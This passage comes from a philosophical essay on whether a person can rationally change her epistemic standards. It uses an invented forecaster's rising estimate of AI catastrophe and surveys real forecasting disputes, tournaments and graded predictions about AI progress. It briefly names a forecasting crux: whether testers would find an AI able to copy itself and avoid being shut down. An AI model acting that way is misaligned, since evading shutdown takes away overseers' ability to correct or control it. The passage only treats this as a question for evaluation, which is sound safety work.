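Van Fraassen gives emotion a role in the change, but he also requires people to show afterwards that the new view is a rightful successor to the old one. A new theory should be successful and explain how the old theory did so well despite being false. MacIntyre makes a similar demand, and the cult member's invented explanations are a problem for both.

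He also thinks the rules people follow are often vague enough to allow their own revision. One example, which he takes from Paul Feyerabend, is the Protestant rule that scripture alone has authority. Another is Newton's rule that scientists should keep what they have inferred from phenomena until further phenomena correct it. Such a rule protects established theories, but it also provides an accepted way to overthrow them. "Only track records count" may be vague in the same way, because it doesn't settle whether the record of a type of argument is a track record. If Mara comes to read the rule as including such records, she may be able to change what she trusts without clearly breaking it.

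Anjan Chakravartty, in *Stance relativism*, contends that voluntarism leads to a form of epistemic relativism, although van Fraassen denies this. Chakravartty doesn't think this relativism stifles debate. Baumann (2011), in *Empiricism, stances, and the problem of voluntarism*, is more worried. He finds some truth in voluntarism but thinks van Fraassen's version threatens to allow irrationality. For example, if rationality forbids only incoherence, the cult member can rationally commit himself to his leader's authority, as long as his beliefs are consistent. A voluntarist can exclude him by adding limits, but Mara and her former self may then disagree about whether her new standards fall within them.

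### Can a commitment create a reason?

Callahan (2019), in *Epistemic Existentialism*, gives choice a larger role than most permissivists do. Other permissivists usually treat a person's standards as a fact about her psychology, like a taste or a habit. Callahan holds that what it is rational for someone to believe depends partly on her active commitments and can change as they do. She offers this as a better answer to White's argument that permissivists can keep their beliefs only by arbitrary choice. A person who has committed herself to a way of weighing evidence has a reason to follow it that she wouldn't have if she merely found herself with it.

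Callahan draws on Ruth Chang's work about commitment in practical life. Chang thinks people can create reasons by committing themselves to something when their other reasons don't settle what to do. Someone with equally strong reasons to become a doctor or a musician might commit herself to music, which would give her a new reason to practise.

If epistemic commitments work in the same way, Mara could create a reason to trust arguments from mechanism only if her other reasons left open whether to trust them. The question wasn't open under her old standards, by which such arguments weren't evidence at all, and it isn't open under her new ones, by which ignoring them means ignoring evidence. Only someone who stands outside both sets, or has real doubts about both, could see this as a question that commitment could settle. Mara may have been in that position for a while during her year of reading.

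Commitment also has an uncertain connection with truth. Podgorski imagines that when you were young, a scientist found two sets of standards that would lead to opposite opinions on some question, tossed a coin, and gave you one of them. He thinks you should lose confidence in your opinion when you learn this, even though the standards you were given approve of it. Schoenfield would see less reason to lose confidence if both sets were rational. If Podgorski is right, it's unclear why choosing the standards yourself would be better than letting the coin choose them, since making them yours doesn't make them more likely to lead to true beliefs. Callahan could reply that no other way of settling the matter would make true beliefs more likely, but that is true only if Mara's other reasons have run out.

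### Attitudes to risk

Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, tries to explain where priors come from without leaving the choice entirely open. He develops the Hurwicz rule discussed earlier. A person's attitude to risk fixes how much weight she gives to the best outcome, the second best, and so on down to the worst. Those weights settle which priors she may adopt, and her priors and evidence together determine what she should believe. Pettigrew thinks rationality permits many attitudes to risk, and therefore many priors.

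Suppose Mara distinguishes three possibilities before she has any evidence: AI causes a catastrophe, serious but limited harm, or neither. When she assesses a prior, she gives its best outcome a weight of 0.6, its middle one 0.3 and its worst 0.1. If she measures accuracy by Brier loss, summed over the three possibilities, the best priors assign them 60%, 30% and 10%, in any order. So she could start with a credence in a catastrophe of 60%, 30% or 10%. If she gave most weight to the worst outcome instead, she would have to give each possibility one third.

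Attitudes to risk therefore explain some of the differences between people's priors, but each person still has several priors to choose from. Pettigrew accepts both kinds of permissivism, though he allows one person a narrower range of priors than he allows people in general.

Now suppose Mara becomes slightly bolder, and her weights change to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If she may choose a prior again, as though she had none, she could go from 10% to 70%, which is a very large change to justify by a slight increase in boldness. If she has to judge the choice by the prior she already has, she will expect to lose accuracy by changing it. So the rule identifies which priors suit her new attitude, but whether she should choose again still depends on which point of view counts.

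In his blog post *Pettigrew on epistemic risk and the demands of rationality*, Wolfgang Schwarz summarises Pettigrew's book, raises some worries about it, and says he prefers a model in which a person's attitude to risk affects how she measures accuracy. On this model, someone who strongly dislikes being wrong should feel uneasy about a credence of 1% that she is the victim of a massive deception, because she would be so badly wrong if she were. She should prefer a more cautious credence. Ideally, each attitude to risk would then permit only one prior, and people could change their attitudes over time without the sudden jumps that Pettigrew's model seems to allow.

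Schwarz's model would make such changes easier to understand, but it wouldn't cover Mara's change. She came to think that arguments from mechanism bear on whether there will be a catastrophe, and a person could come to think that without becoming bolder or more cautious.

### No rule for the change itself

Perhaps we have found no rule that governs Mara's change because there isn't one. Brian Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* defends judging a person's rationality at each time separately. A time-slice is a person as she is at one moment. Hedden holds that, for judging rationality, the relation between two time-slices of one person is not importantly different from that between two people. Sarah Moss has defended a similar view.

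One motive comes from puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a machine destroys someone's body and builds two exact copies. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the original, but each copy can work out what to believe without settling that. What is rational for the copies to believe seems to depend on the evidence they have now. Another motive is the idea that what is rational for a person depends on what her mind can access at the time, and she may no longer have access to her past beliefs.

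*Reasons without Humans*, Lenman's review of Hedden's later book, quotes the book's two central claims. "Synchronicity" holds that every requirement of rationality concerns how a person is at a single time. "Impartiality" holds that when someone works out what to think, her beliefs about her own attitudes at other times should play the same role as her beliefs about other people's attitudes.

On this view, Mara doesn't have to follow her old standards, nor can she use her new ones to justify the change. She was rational a year ago if her credence then was right for that time, and she is rational now if 40% is right for this time. There is nothing more to judge about the change itself. She should treat her former self as she would any other intelligent person who disagrees with her. She should take the disagreement seriously if her former self had a good record, but not just because the earlier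 view was her own.

The time-slice view rejects the puzzle's first premise, that a change of standards can itself be rational or irrational. It can still judge Mara's credence at each time. If uniqueness is true, at least one of her two credences, 10% and 40%, is irrational on her evidence. If people may rationally have different standards, both could be rational, however she got from one to the other.

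### Selling at 10 cents and buying back at 40

The traditional case for rules that connect a person's beliefs at different times is that anyone who breaks them can be certain to lose money. Suppose Mara has taken in all the year's new facts and puts the probability of a catastrophe at 10%, as her old standards require. A ticket pays one dollar if there is a catastrophe and nothing otherwise. She considers 10 cents a fair price, so she is willing to sell the ticket to a bookmaker for that. Later, without any further evidence, she moves to 40% and is willing to buy it back for 40 cents. After both trades she has no ticket and has lost 30 cents, whether or not a catastrophe happens.

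The bookmaker could plan this only if he knew her credence would rise. If it had fallen to 2%, she could have bought the ticket back for 2 cents and made a profit of 8 cents.

But the bookmaker doesn't need to know exactly what Mara will do if he knows how she will respond to each thing that might happen. Suppose she will move to 40% if arguments from mechanism strike her as strong, and stay at 10% if they don't. She gives each outcome a probability of one half, and by her old standards neither has any bearing on a catastrophe. She sells him the ticket for 10 cents, and they agree to cancel the sale if the arguments don't strike her as strong. She also bets him 15 cents, at even odds, that the arguments will strike her as strong. By her old standards both deals are fair.

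| | Sale and repurchase of the ticket | Side bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arguments strike her as strong | −30 cents | +15 cents | −15 cents |
| They don't | 0 | −15 cents | −15 cents |

Planning a fall in one case to balance the rise in the other wouldn't help her. If she would drop to 2.5% whenever the arguments seemed weak, the bookmaker could agree in advance to sell her the ticket for 10 cents in that case, then buy it back for 2.5 cents. She is safe from such schemes if she plans to move to 40% only on evidence that would justify 40% by her old standards, but then she isn't planning to change her standards.

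Paul Teller published an argument of this kind in 1976. Philosophers call it a diachronic Dutch book argument, and *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* cites several decades of debate about it. A "diachronic" requirement concerns how a person's attitudes at different times fit together, while a "synchronic" one concerns her attitudes at one time.

A defender of time-slices can answer that a bookmaker can profit from two people in the same way. David Christensen made this point in 1991 using a married couple. If one spouse is at 10% and the other at 40%, the bookmaker can buy the ticket from the first and sell it to the second, leaving their joint account 30 cents poorer. The loss shows that they disagree, but people can disagree without either being irrational. If Mara is related to her former self as one spouse is to the other, her loss also shows only that the two disagree.

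Mara could also refuse to take part. If she is at 10% and foresees that she will later pay 40 cents for the ticket, she shouldn't sell it now, because that would begin a losing series of trades. But at 10%, she should still be willing to pay up to 30 cents to prevent herself from later buying such a ticket for 40. Once she is at 40%, she will think that money wasted. The spouses could avoid this problem by keeping separate accounts, but Mara has to live with both decisions.

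The argument is therefore strongest against someone who expects her standards to change and makes no allowance for it. Suppose Mara had known when she took a job that her new colleagues would bring her to 40% regardless of the evidence. Then she should have avoided long-term decisions that she would pay to reverse. The argument has much less force against a change nobody could have predicted. If she found out only at the end of the year that she had come to trust arguments from mechanism, no bookmaker could have arranged the trades in advance, and going back to 10% now wouldn't recover any money she had lost.

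### What we miss by looking at single moments

Jennifer Carr argues in *Don't Stop Believing* (2015) that there are fundamental rules about how beliefs should change over time. One of her objections to the time-slice view is that it makes discarding evidence rational. Suppose Mara dislikes having a credence of 10% and drops from her mind the failed predictions of disaster that keep it low. If she then raises her credence to fit the evidence she has left, her beliefs match her evidence at each moment, so someone who judges only single moments has nothing to criticise.

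The defender can answer that if she took a pill to forget the predictions, taking it was an action, and a bad one for someone who wanted accurate beliefs. This answer works for deliberate forgetting, but less well for someone who forgets evidence without deciding to.

Carr also thinks that two people can differ in rationality solely because of how their beliefs change. Suppose rationality permits both of Mara's sets of standards. One person's credence stays at 10% all week. Another person's credence is 10% on Monday, 40% on Tuesday and 10% on Wednesday, with no new evidence, and she changes her standards each time to match. The second person violates no synchronic requirement, since her credence fits her standards each day and both sets are permitted. Yet she seems to be doing something wrong, and we couldn't rely for more than a day on anything she told us.

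This example is convincing against someone who combines permissivism with the time-slice view. A defender of uniqueness can fault the second person on at least one of the days, so they need no rule about change. The objection doesn't show that every change of standards is wrong. A rule against switching back and forth could still permit Mara to change once, for a reason, and then keep her new standards.

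Carr adds that, on one attractive view in the philosophy of mind, all irrationality is fundamentally a matter of how people's attitudes develop over time. Anyone who held that view and accepted only rules about single moments would have to conclude that nobody's beliefs are ever irrational. This is a serious problem for defenders of time-slices if the view of mind is right, but they can reject that view.

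### When to reconsider, and how thoroughly

Podgorski looks for rules for the process of thinking about a question. His central rule is that when someone forms or reaffirms a belief after considering a question, the evidence she took into account should support that belief. He then asks when a person has to reconsider, and how much of her evidence she has to take into account when she does.

He thinks the answers depend partly on a person's circumstances. Someone who hears on the radio about evidence against the thesis of a paper he is writing should normally reconsider the thesis, but not if his flat is on fire. Someone who believes on a friend's word that Joe was at a party last weekend usually doesn't need to check. But if she is at a murder trial where the defence claims Joe was the killer, she should go over everything she remembers about that evening.

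The timing of evidence can matter too. Podgorski compares a person who gets a large amount of evidence against a belief all at once with one who gets the same evidence in tiny pieces, one a month for 20 years. The first has to reconsider. The second may reasonably ignore each piece, because it is so unlikely to make a difference. Suppose the second person begins with 95% credence in the belief, and each month's evidence multiplies her odds by 0.97. The first piece should lower her credence only to about 94.9%. After 240 months, her odds should have fallen from 19:1 to about 1:79, a credence of roughly 1.3%. On Podgorski's view, she may still rationally hold the belief if she has never had a good reason to reopen the question.

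This allows a charitable account of how Mara reasoned a year ago. She may have ignored arguments from mechanism because she had little reason to look into them, not because her standards ruled them out. If she then took a job in AI policy, the question would matter more, and she would have to consider evidence she could reasonably have overlooked before. Each step that led to her change could then be rational.

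But on that account, Mara's standards may not have changed. If she had always been prepared to give such arguments weight when she examined them, the old answer of 10% was wrong even by her old standards, because it left those arguments out. In the original case, however, she had thought about such arguments and decided that they weren't evidence. Under Podgorski's rule, she should believe what the evidence she has considered supports, but she still needs standards to decide what that is.

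In a note on disagreements in philosophy, Podgorski says his view leaves relatively little room for them to be rational on the same evidence, because the participants usually can't excuse themselves by saying they haven't considered the matter. He doesn't claim that his view settles disputes between people who have thought hard about a question. He thinks a person needn't worry much about someone who disagrees because of having thought less about the question. But if someone who disagrees has the same evidence and has thought about it at least as carefully, the person should either reconsider in depth or change her confidence. Mara's former self had read much less than she has, so her earlier disagreement is a fairly weak reason to reopen the question. A colleague who spent the same year reading the same arguments and stayed at 10% gives her a better reason.

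## Judging a change of standards about AI risk

Mara is invented, but the difference between her old and new standards resembles a real disagreement among people who study AI risk. Some want past cases or a tested theory before they will estimate the probability of catastrophe. Others are willing to estimate it by extending current trends and reasoning step by step about where they lead.

### Asking for a reference class

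Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, defend the stricter view. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and object to treating it as "akin to a separate species". They mean this as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and advice about how to treat it.

They set out their rules about evidence in an earlier essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. She can count past cases, as an insurer does with car accidents, if she has a reference class (a set of past events similar enough to the one she is forecasting). She can calculate the probability from a theory, as scientists do when they use thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones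 happen. Or she can rely on her own judgment and point to her forecasting record.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that reference classes, theory and judgment all fail to give a reliable probability of human extinction caused by AI. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths as reference classes, but none of them shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Nobody has a theory of technological progress and government comparable to the physics used to predict asteroid impacts. Narayanan and Kapoor call subjective probabilities, which rest on judgment, "feelings dressed up as numbers". They wouldn't take aliens more seriously if someone with an excellent record of predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, because skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another.

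They also argue mathematically that no track record could expose someone who systematically overestimates rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. To have a 95% chance of seeing the first score better, we would need about a hundred million forecasts with logarithmic loss, or a trillion with Brier loss.

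This seems too strong. In the calculation, the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in the questions hides the small difference in skill. We estimate that if both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough to detect the difference under either measure. A large overestimate is easier to detect. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events expects about three of them to happen. If each really has a one-in-a-million chance, almost certainly none will, and her own forecasts give that outcome a probability of only about 5%. But her record on these events would count against her forecast about AI only if she was making the same kind of mistake in both.

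Narayanan and Kapoor accept some forecasting about AI. They agree that someone who has often predicted AI milestones correctly will probably do well on later ones, and they would welcome more forecasts of economic and social effects, such as changes in the labour market.

By her old standards, Mara took track records to support a credence of 1%, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think the available records don't support any particular number. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal gives a reason to distrust low numbers too. Extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny probability of extinction, but it would describe current AI and not the future systems people worry about. If someone moved from having no number to 40%, we couldn't use her old standards to calculate how much accuracy she should have expected to lose, but Narayanan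 and Kapoor could still say she had no justification for the move.

### Extending trends

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a detailed scenario written by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. *The AI 2027 Report* (2025) describes the scenario as their best guess about the effects of superhuman AI, informed by "trend extrapolations, wargames, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI, and previous forecasting successes".

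A detailed scenario is unlikely to be right in every detail. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland accepts this and says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but he still thinks it is valuable to work out a possible future in detail and offer specific hypotheses. His group can then compare the scenario with events. If events are roughly on track, the group estimates how fast they are moving relative to the scenario and speeds up or slows down the rest of its forecast to match.

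The group also appeals to a track record. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a blog post about what AI would look like by 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presents it as remarkably accurate, with some misses. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. The increase in AI propaganda he expected did not happen. The record is impressive, but it is one person's, and people noticed it partly because it turned out well. To judge how strong this evidence is, we would also need to see similar forecasts that failed.

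Both sides therefore accept track records as evidence. They disagree about whether a good record of predicting AI's progress is strong evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and about how much to trust the arguments that connect the two.

### What each side finds wrong with the other

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object that arguments about AI catastrophe depend on steps nobody has tested. Some forecasters assume that a machine as capable as a person would need about as many computations as a human brain, and estimate how many the brain performs. Narayanan and Kapoor consider both assumptions far weaker than those used for asteroids, and point out that neither bears on whether people would lose control of such a machine.

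Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust test scores as a measure of progress. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number, but only because the question defined intelligence by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They don't think exam results even show whether AI will replace workers. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan treats inventing a method, turning it into products and adopting those products as separate stages, and he stresses the large gap between a model and a useful product.

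Their last complaint is about who makes the forecasts. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. If election forecasters shared a bias, a few elections would reveal it, but forecasts about AI risk can't be corrected in a similar way.

On the other side, Hickman, who discloses that she works for Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that putting probabilities on unique or rare events is useful in general and can be useful for policy. *AI is Not Normal Technology* criticises how Narayanan and Kapoor choose their comparison. According to this critique, they infer from the claim that AI's effects will arrive gradually that AI is continuous with past technologies, and then conclude that it is normal. But the effects might be gradual only at first.

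This criticism has some force, because comparing AI with electricity also involves choosing a reference class, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that no choice is clearly correct. They could answer that electricity is a fair guide to how quickly a technology spreads, even though it can't give a probability of extinction. But then the comparison can't show that the probability is low either.

A reader commenting on their essay found a related problem with their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk reliably, the reader asked, how can they know what would increase it? They promised to argue for the claim in a later essay, and that argument would have to satisfy the rules they apply to everyone else.

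Part of the dispute is about where to set the bar for responding to a risk, not about epistemic standards. Narayanan and Kapoor don't mind people forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, but they object to governments using the forecasts to restrict what people may do. They put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. *Big bang, low bar*, which criticises an editorial in *Nature* for dismissing fears about AI, argues that the bar for taking such a risk seriously should be low. Someone could change her mind about where to set the bar without changing how she weighs evidence.

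### Eight weeks of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on risks to humanity. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with exceptional records of forecasting other events. The two groups had spent months trying to persuade each other, and few people changed their minds.

In April and May 2023 the Institute brought together people who disagreed even more. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a sceptical group and a concerned group of 11 people each. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in the field. The concerned participants were experts recommended by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. Over eight weeks both groups read background material, wrote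 forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The two groups forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse that kept the population or the world economy tiny for at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's odds were about 333 times the sceptics' at the start and about 208 times at the end. Little of this small change was due to the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

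The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that learning the answer would narrow the gap for the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

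This result counts against two simple explanations of the disagreement. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so they were not just misunderstanding each other, and they did not mainly disagree about what would happen by 2030. But the disagreement that remained after they read the same material is not all due to different standards. The participants had spent years learning different things before they met, and eight weeks wouldn't remove that difference.

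Some of the gap looks like a difference in standards. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help in forecasting. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. Both are generalisations from the past, so the groups disagreed partly about which reference class to use, not only about whether to use one.

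Their disagreement was also narrower than the headline figures suggest. When asked about a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, including very low human wellbeing, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Several sceptics said a 1% risk was already very high. The groups disagreed strongly about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

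So little agreement after so much discussion may be discouraging, but it isn't unique to AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with opponents in this way whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and the rest gave more complicated answers.

### Forecasts that both sides can check

We can look for evidence that counts under both sets of standards, as Mara could when she tested herself on settled questions. Forecasts of AI milestones are a good place to start, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept them and the AI Futures Project publishes them for others to check.

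The first major results came in 2025 and 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the first year of their scenario with what happened. Measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as they predicted, but most of their descriptions of what AI would be like were on schedule.

Other forecasters underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late-2025 survey of its expert panel. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 reached 33%. The Institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three other tests. However, a reader pointed out that the programming set had only 15 problems,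 so 33% meant solving five, and that earlier models had between them already solved three.

A third group did better on average. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025. The AI Digest ran the survey, and most respondents found it through the Digest's posts on X and monthly newsletter. Three-quarters thought advanced AI had more than a 10% chance of leading to something as bad as extinction.

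| Forecaster | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Score on a test of fixing real software, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| AI 2027 | OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| 2025 survey (median) | Score on very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| 2025 survey (median) | Score on cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| 2025 survey (median) | Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
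| Institute's panel (median expert) | Score on hard programming problems in 2026 | 14% | at least 33% |
| Institute's panel (median expert) | Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

The last row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), where a task's length is the time a human expert would need to do it. METR published the 3.1-hour result while the survey was still open, so progress that the experts expected to take until December had nearly happened by early May.

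The results do not clearly favour one set of standards. The AI Futures Project expected too much progress on most measures, and the Institute's experts expected too little on the ones listed here. Neither group is made up of people who follow Narayanan and Kapoor's rules, and the two made none of these forecasts themselves, so the experts' errors aren't theirs.

Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasts of effects outside the laboratory, so the revenue figures matter most for them. Revenue grew faster than the 2025 survey predicted and slightly faster than AI 2027 predicted. But the AI Futures Project had expected AI to speed up research more than it did. In a randomised trial, METR found that experienced programmers took longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. In response, Lifland and Kokotajlo lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping at that time, accepting a kind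 of evidence the other side also trusts.

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions. Its expected dates for advanced AI moved later during 2025. Then its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for a fully automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier again. So the group's method lets results count against its forecasts, at least on speed. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* notes that the scenario's claims about whether AI systems share human goals are much harder to grade, and those claims matter more for the risk.

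### Does accuracy about next year carry over to 2100?

The argument for catastrophe is that someone will build very powerful AI and that it will then cause a disaster. Short-range forecasts mainly test the first part, on which the two groups in the 2023 study already agreed. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. If a catastrophe requires AI of this kind, and the medians can be combined, the sceptics thought such AI would lead to one about 0.13% of the time and the concerned group about 23% of the time, a difference that even perfect forecasts of test scores would barely reduce.

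Timing is an exception. The sceptics expected a long delay between powerful AI and AI that dominates the future, and they put much of the long-term risk after 2100. If AI kept improving faster than they forecast, they would have some reason to expect that risk sooner, without changing how they weigh theoretical arguments. This reason may not be strong. According to Epoch AI, Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who expects advanced AI to take decades, disagree largely about what test scores mean rather than how fast they will rise. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outdo human workers at everything by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

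How much a short-range record should change someone's mind depends on how likely she thinks it is that skill carries over. Suppose Mara is still using her old standards and sees that people who trust arguments from mechanism forecast next year's AI better than people who don't. If skill carries over to long-range risk, she gives this result a probability of 0.8 if such arguments are a good guide to the risk and 0.2 if they aren't. If skill doesn't carry over, the result has a probability of 0.5 either way. Let t be the probability that skill carries over. Then the result multiplies her odds that the arguments are a good guide to the risk by

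(0.5 + 0.3t) / (0.5 − 0.3t).

That is 4 if she is certain that skill carries over, about 1.9 if t is 0.5, and 1.1 if t is 0.1. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably choose a value near zero, as they do for the election forecaster who predicts aliens. The AI Futures Project relies on a higher value when it uses its 2025 results to adjust forecasts for later years, though those forecasts concern the speed of progress, not the chance of disaster.

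Both sides could investigate the value of t. Someone could collect old forecasts about other technologies and check whether the people who were right about the next year were also right about the next 30 years. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the Institute's summary of the 2023 project, proposes a study even closer to Mara's problem, which would test whether people who trust theoretical arguments make more accurate forecasts. The summary leaves open how much a group's better forecasts up to 2030 should make us trust its forecasts for 2100.

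Past AI forecasts give a small sample of how multi-step arguments go wrong. The researcher Ajeya Cotra built a model of when transformative AI would arrive. According to a retrospective quoted by a reader of the AI Futures Project's grading, she predicted spending and the cost of computing well, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when they improved by about 200%. That mistake and a few smaller ones in the same direction were enough to throw off the model's answer. This supports the sceptics' distrust of long arguments but gives them no reason to expect slow progress, since the model underestimated how fast AI would improve.

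The crux about METR avoids some of these problems because it concerns a dangerous ability rather than general progress. The sceptics said a real demonstration of that ability would shift their view, and the concerned group said years without one would reassure them. Each side named in advance a result that would count against its view, so neither could easily dismiss that result later by appealing to its own standards.

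### Holden Karnofsky's change of mind

Holden Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy. In 2012 he published a sceptical assessment of an organisation that worked on AI risk. By 2016 he had made AI risk a priority for Open Philanthropy and explained publicly why he had changed his mind.

According to *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, he cited two influences in his explanation, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on such risks. They led him to what he called a new interpretation, that no field, academic or otherwise, is "the locus of relevant expertise" on risks from advanced AI. He thought that nobody clearly qualified as an expert, and knew of no one who had put more thought into the subject than Bostrom and the staff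 of MIRI, a research institute devoted to it. He said that he had misjudged the cause before and hoped to recognise the next one faster.

The book and the letter are new evidence. A book can contain facts and objections new to the reader, and someone who cares what informed people think should take notice when they sign a letter. The reinterpretation is harder to classify. It might be a change in his belief about whether a group of people with the relevant knowledge exists, or a change in his rule about what to believe when no such group supports a claim.

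We can tell these apart by asking what his earlier rule was. If it was to follow experts wherever there are any, discovering that there were none left him free to examine the arguments himself. His former self could have accepted this as a correction, and his standards need not have changed. If the rule was to give little credence to any alarming claim that no established field supported, the discovery should have made no difference. He would have needed a new rule to become more confident because of arguments from Bostrom and MIRI.

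The quoted words fit either reading. They don't include credences for 2012 and 2016, so we can't divide his change into factors as we did with Mara's. A post he wrote in between, *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), fits the first reading slightly better. It contrasts following one chain of reasoning to its conclusion with combining several perspectives and limiting the influence of each. He favoured the second for making decisions. A book of arguments and a letter from people in the field are two different perspectives, so someone who reasoned that way could have become more worried about AI without breaking his own rules.

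The most likely sign of a change in standards is in his post *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), which discusses how much weight to give metrics and feedback loops when assessing an idea, as well as AI risk and the effective altruism community. If he came to rely less on measurable results, he changed something close to Mara's old rule about track records. But this was at least partly a change in his view of what makes a project worth funding. Open Philanthropy had adopted what it called hits-based giving, which means accepting that most grants may fail if a few succeed on a large scale. Under this approach, a project with a 5% chance of success is worth funding if success would be worth more than 20 times the cost. A funder can start supporting such projects without becoming more confident that they will work.

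The part of the change that came from the book and the letter was therefore acceptable by his old standards, provided they counted as good evidence under those standards. But *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* describes Open Philanthropy's preliminary investigation as informal discussions with researchers and investors who had already raised the alarm. People chosen in that way would probably have sounded worried whether or not the risk was serious, so his old standards should have given their agreement less weight than that of people chosen at random. Whether the old standards also allowed the reinterpretation depends on which rule about experts he had held.

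By his new standards the whole change was an improvement, and he called his earlier view a misjudgment. That is weak evidence that the change was an improvement unless he had grounds he would have accepted in 2012. The open letter is the best candidate, because it was a public event and he could have said beforehand that such a letter would change his mind.

If the change must meet both the old and the new standards, it passes in full on the first reading of his rule about experts. On the second reading, it passes only as far as the smaller increase in concern that the book and letter justified under the old rule. These documents show that Karnofsky got new evidence, changed his view of who the experts were, and changed what he was willing to fund. They don't establish that he changed his epistemic standards about AI risk.
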